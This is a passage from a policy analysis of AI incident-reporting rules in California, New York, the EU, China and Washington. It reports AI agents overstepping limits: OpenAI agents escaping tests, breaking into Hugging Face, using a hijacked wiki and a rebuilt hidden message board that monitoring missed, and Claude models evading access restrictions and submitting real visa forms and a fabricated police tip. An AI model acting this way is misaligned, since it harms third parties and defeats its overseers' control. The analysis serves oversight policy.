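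Two of the order's provisions directly concern reporting. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. He also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. It is doubtful that a commission set up to regulate communications has the power to do this for AI.

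Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can preempt a state law, so an executive order cannot. The threat of federal lawsuits did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the state's law eight days after the order, or Illinois, which followed in 2026. Akerman's lawyers think Illinois kept its combination of disclosure and audits modest to avoid constitutional and political trouble.

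The companies' part in this campaign has also drawn suspicion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of warning of catastrophe while demanding federal preemption and immunity from laws against collusion. Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get more state regulation, whereas Teachout suspects that the industry's warnings are meant to free it from state law. People on both sides of the preemption dispute can therefore see the same disclosure as lobbying, but for opposite goals.

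The effect of preemption on incident reporting would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress replaced them with a federal reporting duty, developers would report to a different recipient. If it only stopped states from enforcing their laws, developers would have no general duty to report critical safety incidents to anyone in the United States.

### California's federal substitute

SB 53 already contains a way for California to step aside without preemption. The emergency office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal document must meet two conditions:

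1. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
2. Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The federal document need not require any report to California. A developer that wants to use it as a substitute declares its intent to the emergency office, and California then treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates California law. If the federal document stops meeting the two conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

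Guidance documents are eligible, so California could enforce federal guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. If the state decided that the guidance three federal agencies published in October 2026 was equivalent to SB 53 and designated it, a developer that chose to rely on it would be legally bound to follow it. The federal definition of a control incident requires no injury, so in that respect the guidance is stricter than the state's law. It may not match SB 53 on deadlines or on every category of incident.

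California would have trouble enforcing the clause. To prove that a developer had failed to report to Washington, the state would need to know what the developer had sent there, and the federal recipient might refuse to say. The clause works well only when the two governments cooperate, which they may not do while fighting over who should regulate AI.

People would read politics into the decision to designate. A Democratic administration in Sacramento could look partisan if it rejected a Trump administration standard, or look as if it had surrendered if it accepted one. The statutory test helps a little, because the office can publish a comparison of the two sets of rules. But the test's wording, "substantially equivalent", leaves almost as much to judgement as "materially increased".

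### One federal recipient or several

The argument for a single federal recipient of incident reports begins with national security. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress as well as the states to act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. They are puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internally used models, which could keep important information inside an agency in Illinois. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California Democrats in Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said after the breach that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

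With a single recipient, companies would also not have to meet different deadlines. That recipient would decide whether an incident qualifies, whereas New York and California could disagree about the Hugging Face breach even though their laws use the same words.

Those who want to keep several recipients for incident reports doubt that Congress will act. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress does. Akerman's lawyers think the Illinois statute may become the national baseline in practice if no federal law passes.

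California Governor Newsom told state agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting a tougher law, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on 18 November, two days after Bonta's lawsuit.

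Political distrust is a further reason to send reports to several recipients, but also a reason not to. Suppose each recipient has a 30% chance of burying a report to protect a political ally. If three recipients decide independently, the chance that all of them bury it is under 3%. But the risk of political use adds up across recipients, just as it does across successive administrations. If each recipient adds a 5% risk, the company in the worked example would be only just willing to report to two recipients and would stay silent with three. This ignores the extra cost of filing more reports, which would make the company even less willing.

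The calculation also assumes that the recipients act independently. Democrats governed California, New York and Illinois when those laws passed, so the three states might respond the same way to a report that embarrassed a company close to the White House. One of those states and one federal agency under a Republican president would check each other better than the three states would, and fewer recipients could misuse the report.

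## Reports to the European Union, and vulnerability reports to governments

A developer that must report to US states may also have to report to the European Union. In July 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its law, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI. Federal politicians may resent a report to a foreign regulator. A company may also fear that the government receiving its report will use the technical details for spying or hacking.

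### What the AI Act and its code require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

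The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system's malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

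Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The list does not include hacking itself. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting each kind of event.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
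| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring delays the deadline, as it does in California. The developer must explain the chain of events and the root cause, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It must also send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep its records for at least five years. California requires far less, since a single paragraph can satisfy its law.

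Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that it also lets the Commission and member states share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They want the United States to use this route, because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters to American security.

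The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's statement protects companies less than a rule limiting how reports can be used, because the AI Office can still open an inquiry based on a report. Since August 2026 the office has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

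A fine that large could lead a company to report even if it strongly feared political use of the report. In the reporting model's worked example, a concealment penalty of 190 million would make reporting cheaper than concealment even if political use were certain. The maximum EU fine exceeds that figure once a company's turnover passes about 6.3 billion. But the model assumes that the company knows it must report and would pay the full penalty for concealment, and neither is certain in the EU.

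The EU rules are also better suited to accountability than to learning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a parallel duty for high-risk systems, lists both early warning and accountability as purposes. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that for frontier models, the EU does not require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other developers.

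### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report the breach.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the breach probably did not have to be reported to the European Union, because the model was unreleased and the test internal, while the duty to report applies to models already on the market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, disagree about this breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

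Both parts of that position can be true, partly because of which models were involved. The agents ran on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, says the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. That argument will fail if the next breakout involves only unreleased models, even if the damage is worse. Developers often test their most capable models before release, so the duty to report could be missing where the risk is greatest.

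The Commission has suggested two ways to close the gap. In September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October an official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

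If internal use counts as market placement, a developer might have to report a near miss, such as a serious incident that never left its own network. If the duty applies only when an escape affects the EU market, the developer could keep the incident private.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as a model in service. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case judgement does not give companies legal certainty. Case-by-case judgement can also raise the same suspicions as the deception category in California's law.

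### What OpenAI told the AI Office

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the company's notice about the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders can't check whether it contains everything the code requires.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a dormant German wiki, which its agents had taken over and used to exchange messages, but he would not say when the report arrived (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The agents had used the site in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September, so the date would show whether the company had reported without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki at all. The Next Web's article appears to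 be earlier, so a filing made after Euractiv's article would not explain the contradiction. A public register showing only the date and subject of each report would have shown which article was correct.

Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online library of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the library in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which would explain the lack of a report without any political motive.

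The AI Office has since sent information requests to over 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of. The unit that enforces the rules had 36 people in August, according to The Next Web.

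### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration accuses the EU of using technology rules to take money from American companies and to censor Americans. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries whose digital rules discriminate against US technology, and complained that such rules spare Chinese companies. That December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation.

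The Commission answers that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to every company regardless of nationality. It said it fined X for transparency failures, such as misleading blue check marks, and that the fine had nothing to do with censorship. It has also pursued the Chinese-owned platforms AliExpress, Temu and TikTok. But most of the largest platforms are American, so even neutral rules would lead mostly to cases against American companies. A fair test would compare how the Commission treats American and other companies for the same conduct.

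AI incident reports have little to do with speech, but the third category in the Act's definition, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, could connect them. If officials applied that category to a chatbot's racist abuse, the US administration could call the duty to report it censorship. The US mission to the EU had already urged the Commission to abandon the code in April 2025, according to Bloomberg.

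Congress can also use a company's correspondence with the European Union as evidence. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. His committee's staff then published a report that drew on non-public documents about the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind European officials and do not stop an American committee from demanding the company's own copy. A developer could therefore be accused of helping a foreign censor because it filed a report that European law required.

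There is no public evidence that the dispute has changed what any developer reported to the AI Office. OpenAI notified the office about Hugging Face while the dispute was going on, and uncertainty about the law could explain the gaps in its other reporting. An effect would be hard to detect, because a company that withheld a report to avoid trouble with the US government would have no reason to announce it. The dispute could also make it harder for the two governments to agree on the confidentiality terms that sharing reports would require.

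### China's 48-hour rule for software flaws

A government can also exploit the contents of a report. A description of an unfixed software flaw gives it a possible way into every computer that runs the software. Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software and network equipment there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also restricts publishing details before a fix exists and forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

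In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US policy institute, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked with the military. On its web form, the ministry also asked for details that the published rule didn't require, including where in the code someone could trigger the flaw.

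The study shows that intelligence officers could obtain the reports, but not that they used any particular one in an attack. In 2022 Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but the hackers may instead have become better at finding flaws themselves. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a separate database, run by the Ministry of State Security, was slower to publish flaws that Chinese hacking groups were exploiting. It later found that some of the database's publication dates had been changed.

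Companies have reason to take the ministry's wishes seriously. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. Security researchers normally report flaws to the maintainers, who can write the fix. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

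### The EU's 24-hour rule and the experts' letter

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a first warning within 24 hours. The Act covers software and connected devices, but usually not standalone online services. Its deadline is shorter than China's, but its reporting duty covers far fewer flaws.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any flaw the supplier learns of in its product | Flaws that a malicious actor is already exploiting |
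| First report | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Recipient | An industry ministry | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Technical detail | Required in the first report | Fullest account due after a fix is available |

The act also requires reports of severe security incidents that affect a product. The Commission's original proposal had a stricter rule on reporting flaws, and in October 2023 more than 50 security experts published an open letter against it. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of software with unfixed flaws, which an agency could use for spying or hackers could steal. Researchers might also stop telling manufacturers about flaws if doing so led to a report to governments. The signatories asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and wanted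 manufacturers to report a flaw only once a fix was available, within 72 hours of its release.

Theft was a realistic concern. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states used one of them in attacks that disabled hospitals and companies. Supporters of early reporting could answer that the EU rule covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, and that waiting for a fix would leave other potential victims without a warning.

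The final act kept the 24-hour deadline but added three safeguards. The first limits the detail required in early reports. In the initial warning, the manufacturer reports little more than that someone is exploiting a flaw in a particular product and where in the EU the product is available. A second notice, due within 72 hours, describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. The full account is not due until 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

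The second safeguard is delay. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but in exceptional cases it can wait if sharing would create a security risk. The third safeguard is restricted access. In the most sensitive cases ENISA, too, at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the attack.

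If each of the 27 national teams and ENISA had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report, giving all 28 the full text would raise the chance of at least one leak from 1%, with a single recipient, to about 25% (1 − 0.99²⁸). Restricting access doesn't help if the team that receives the report misuses it. The final act lacks the explicit ban on intelligence use that the experts requested, and such a ban would be hard to enforce because spies rarely reveal how they learned of a flaw. Withholding the details until a fix exists protects companies even if officials break their promises.

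### What an AI report could give a state

An AI incident report can include details of a software flaw, along with much else. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. A government that received a detailed report before the flaw was fixed could have used it against others. A company might fear this from its own government too, given the political appointees who allegedly wanted secret flaws in a voting machine.

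Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report should answer, such as how secure the test environment was, what prompts and incentives the models had, and how long the company took to notice the breach. These answers could also help a hostile state.

| Detail in the report | How a state could use it | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw the model exploited | To enter other computers that run the software | When users install a fix |
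| Weakness in the test environment | To look for the same weakness at other developers | When those developers correct it |
| What the company's monitoring missed | To plan a theft of the model's weights | When the monitoring improves |
| Prompts and missing safeguards | To make another model carry out similar attacks | Possibly not for years |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | To judge how far ahead the developer is | When comparable models are public |

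OpenAI's own account of the breach shows how revealing such details can be. According to Küsters, two OpenAI employees said in a conference talk in August that the agents had built their message board in an internal software tool. OpenAI cleared the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring for such behaviour missed it, and staff discovered the problem about two months later because of an unrelated outage. Other developers could use this account to check their own tools, but a thief could learn from it that unusual activity might go unnoticed for weeks if it didn't overload the system.

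OpenAI chose to make those facts public, presumably after deciding what was safe to reveal. A developer with five days to report has less time to decide, and may not yet know which other companies share the weakness. The EU's method for software flaws could help. The developer would immediately tell the regulator that a model had escaped and whose systems it had entered, then send the technical explanation after the affected companies had made repairs. It would report the software flaw directly to the company that can fix it.

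Delay works less well for problems with the model's behaviour, because a developer can't correct them as neatly as a line of code. Küsters warns that a system may return to the same behaviour by another route after its developer closes the first. If the regulator waited for a complete fix, it might never receive the explanation. Alternatively, the developer could keep the most sensitive logs and let inspectors read them on its premises. The regulator would hold fewer secrets that a spy could steal or a later government could misuse, but it would depend on the developer to preserve the logs and show all of them.

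A developer could also exaggerate the danger of disclosure to hide an embarrassing mistake. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can mark its information as sensitive, but the national team decides whether to delay sharing it. An AI regulator would need similar authority and enough technical staff to judge whether disclosing a detail would be dangerous.

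## Anthropic's October 2026 report to an administration it had sued

Developers also have to decide whether to trust their own government with a report. In early October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department and the White House that its models had misused government websites. Six weeks earlier, a federal judge had ruled that the same administration had illegally punished the company for criticising it.

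### The dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute began over how the armed forces could use Claude. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reports that the Defense Department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The two sides negotiated for months and reached an impasse over those exceptions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

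On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures later that month.

The government argued that Anthropic was endangering national security. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. This difficulty is real, because a department that can't inspect a model has to trust the supplier, and it may reasonably be wary of one that objects to some of its plans.

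In her ruling of 27 August, Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. But she found that it had done much more than decline to buy from Anthropic, and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and ordered it to withdraw its directives.

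The government said it would appeal. Anthropic was also challenging a separate designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. President Biden appointed Judge Lin, so some of the administration's supporters may see her ruling as partisan too.

After Lin's order in March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer, said publicly that the ban still stood. He may have been referring to the separate designation, which Hegseth had made, and officials often defend their department's position during a lawsuit. But Michael is now one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and is in charge of designing the process developers will use to report incidents. A company that remembers the dispute may hesitate to send a candid report through a channel he designed.

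The administration had also acted against Anthropic in June, when it imposed export controls after Amazon warned about a jailbreak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and applied to both foreigners inside the United States and customers abroad. An official said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority seemed to have become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)).

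### What Anthropic disclosed

In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company grouped the incidents into four kinds. Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
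- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages.

The model that filed the visa applications had instructions to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it incomplete, as Hoefer notes.

The false homicide tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its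 Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The two errors need different fixes. A clear ban on submitting forms might have prevented the false tip. The model that filed the visa applications had already been assigned only a practice form, so Anthropic also needed to keep it off the live site. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch this behaviour. It is also changing its training to make models less likely to work around a restriction when they cannot complete a task.

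Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official. In this case the department identified only itself, but a developer can't count on a government to keep private the details that the developer left out of its own report.

### From event to detection to notice

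The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities had criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The two months include two delays with different causes, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time.

The table assumes that "late September", when Anthropic says it discovered the incidents, means between the 21st and the 30th.

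| | Visa applications | False homicide tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Detection | Late September | Late September |
| Notice to the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Time from event to detection | 16–22 weeks for May, 3–9 weeks for August | 9–11 weeks |
| Time from detection to notice | 8–17 days | 7–16 days |

The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. At least 65 of those days passed before Anthropic detected the tip. Political distrust can't explain that part of the delay, because a company can't withhold an incident it hasn't noticed. Faster detection would have required better monitoring.

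Distrust could explain part of the remaining one or two weeks, but so could ordinary work such as reading the logs, looking for similar cases and consulting lawyers. No public evidence shows how Anthropic spent that time. Anthropic is also the only public source for the date of detection.

Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline appears to have applied to the notices. New York's law was not yet in force, and the incidents probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. If the deadlines had applied, the notices would have met California's or missed it by at most two days, and would have missed New York's by several days.

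The late discovery looked worse because Anthropic had reported in September that a search of its models' transcripts, the records of what they had done, found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, described the search. An initial scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

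By then the models had already submitted all the visa applications and the false tip. The company considers those incidents much less severe than the break-ins, so its two announcements do not contradict each other. But a reader who took the September announcement as a general assurance would have reason to doubt the next one.

### What the task force said

Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, a day after it told the State Department and two days after it told the police. Curi and colleagues published the task force's full statement that evening.

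The leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Unauthorized" is accurate, since neither agency had agreed to take part in a test. "Fraudulent" is harder to justify. It fits the content of the tip, which included a witness account the model had made up, but fraud usually implies intent, and nothing public suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive the police or the State Department. Readers who saw only the statement could easily have concluded that the company had tried to cheat the government.

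In the statement, the leaders acknowledged that Anthropic had contacted them and had discovered the incidents itself, and they passed on its assurance that the activity had stopped. They did not credit the company for coming forward, and they left out the State Department's finding that nobody had hacked its systems.

Their demand that all developers report incidents immediately, a process they called "not optional", left several things unclear:

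- **What counts.** The leaders did not define an incident, so a developer could not tell whether it had to report a near miss.
- **When the time starts.** "Immediately" could mean immediately after the event or after its discovery. A company with poor monitoring would struggle to meet a deadline that ran from the event.
- **Where the duty comes from.** The leaders cited no statute. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, an accord that Trump has called "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
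- **What happens to those who don't comply.** The leaders wrote that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they did not name a penalty.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October.

The demand could still do harm even though it stated no penalty. A company can plan for a fine of up to $1 million, like California's, but not for a sanction that officials will choose later. Developers knew from June that the administration could impose export controls overnight. That threat would encourage reporting if they expected the administration to use such powers only against companies that hid incidents, but discourage it if they thought a company that reported might also face them.

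The statement also offered no protection to companies that report incidents. The leaders expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, but they did not promise to limit how officials could use a report. They also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and those affected. Anthropic had already told the police that it would publish a report that day, so the demand changed little for Anthropic (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). It would matter more to a company willing to inform the government only in confidence.

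### Was the response political?

There is a good case that the task force responded properly. Anthropic's models had sent false or unwanted submissions to public agencies, which learned of them weeks or months later. Investigators could have wasted time on an invented witness, although the Philadelphia site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The government would have looked negligent if it had stayed silent about misuse of its own systems.

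The reaction in Philadelphia supports this view. The city's police had no part in the Pentagon dispute and no known political quarrel with Anthropic, yet they too publicly criticised the delay. They reminded technology companies that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met company representatives.

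Judge Lin compared what the Pentagon said it feared with what it did, and the same comparison helps assess the task force's response. Its leaders said they wanted to protect government systems and the public. They asked Anthropic to inform those affected, repair any damage and prevent a repeat, which fits that aim. They did not announce a ban or cancel a contract, so their response looks much more like accountability than the February designation did.

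But the word "fraudulent" went beyond the known facts, and the leaders made their criticism public immediately. Other developers could conclude that coming forward leads to public blame from the White House. They might do so even if the leaders meant only to be firm, because public blame can damage a company's reputation regardless of what officials intended.

The statement is weak evidence that the task force was singling out Anthropic. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the task force is hostile to Anthropic and a 50% chance that it is even-handed. The developer expects a hostile task force to criticise late notice like this 95% of the time, and an even-handed one 80% of the time. The criticism should then raise its estimate that the task force is hostile to only 54%, whereas no criticism would have lowered it to 20%. On these hypothetical figures, the leaders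 could have reduced suspicion by welcoming the report, and by more than their criticism of the delay increased it.

A better test would be how the task force treats a similar incident at a company the administration likes. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, but the White House did not form the task force until the end of that month, so a lack of comment from the task force at the time would prove nothing. Even a later comparison would have to match the incidents on severity, whether they involved government systems and how quickly the company gave notice.

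### Whether Anthropic's disclosures are lobbying

Anthropic's critics suspect that it publicises danger to gain influence. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in response to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI systems were becoming. Sacks objected to predictions and to the company's support for state regulation, not to an incident report.

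Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied about a week later. He said the company preferred a uniform federal standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He also denied that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, which he called important customers, and noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

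The exemption Amodei cites in his reply weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A company that already tests its models extensively can support rules that would cost its large competitors more, and it can also sincerely believe that those rules are necessary.

The October report is a poor example of fear-mongering. If Anthropic had been trying to frighten legislators, it would probably have chosen a more alarming incident than a spam message on a police website. It wrote that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Submitting a web form takes little skill, so the report did not advertise a powerful model in the way Klonick thinks OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach did.

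The report could still have served Anthropic's interests. The company filed for a stock market listing in late October, less than three weeks after the report. Reassuring readers that the incidents were minor could help with investors, and disclosing them first could protect the company from later accusations of hiding them. Frequent reports also support its reputation for caution. These motives would tempt a company to play down an incident, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating danger. Readers who suspect both will find reason to distrust the report whether it sounds alarming or reassuring.

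Even a reader who thinks Anthropic is lobbying can accept that the main events happened, because the Philadelphia police found the tip in the site's records and the State Department confirmed the number of visa applications. Anthropic's judgement that the other cases had little effect is harder to check, because the company didn't name the organisations.

The administration also used the disclosure to support its own policy. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax in September, but the task force's leaders accepted this one as fact and cited it to justify a larger federal role. An accurate report can help anyone who wants more oversight, including a government that distrusts the company that wrote it.

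### What other developers might conclude

Anthropic reported the incident despite its dispute with the administration, so this level of distrust does not always stop a company from doing so. The disclosure is some evidence of candour, because the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them and might never have connected it with an AI company.

Anthropic had unusual reasons to disclose. It had been sharing transcripts with the outside evaluator METR, had promised more frequent public reports and was preparing to sell shares to investors who could sue if it concealed something important. Its staff might also have revealed the incidents if it had not. A company with less outside scrutiny and a lower public profile could face the same administration and decide to say nothing.

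In its October securities filing, Anthropic warned that governments could "selectively" target it because of its work with policymakers and its public statements on AI safety. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, reports that the possible measures included investigations, licensing restrictions and immigration action against its employees. US authorities approved H-1B work visas for 219 people at the company between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, so immigration action could make it harder for Anthropic to keep its researchers.

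The filing is evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to mention it, but not that retaliation was likely. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning also concerned the company's policy positions in general, and Anthropic still reported the visa applications to the department that issues visas.

Nobody can tell from this case how many incidents other companies withheld, or whether the task force's statement changed their decisions. If public disclosures fell after 9 October, the cause could be fear, fewer incidents or a switch to confidential reports, and it would be impossible to tell which without the companies' own logs.

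## The federal reporting process since October 2026

When Anthropic reported to the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, the task force was less than two weeks old and had not designed a way to receive reports. Since then, federal officials have put someone in charge of designing one, published voluntary practices, recommended leniency for companies that report, and told prosecutors how to weigh self-reporting. None of these steps is based on a law that requires AI developers to report incidents.

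### The task force and the accord

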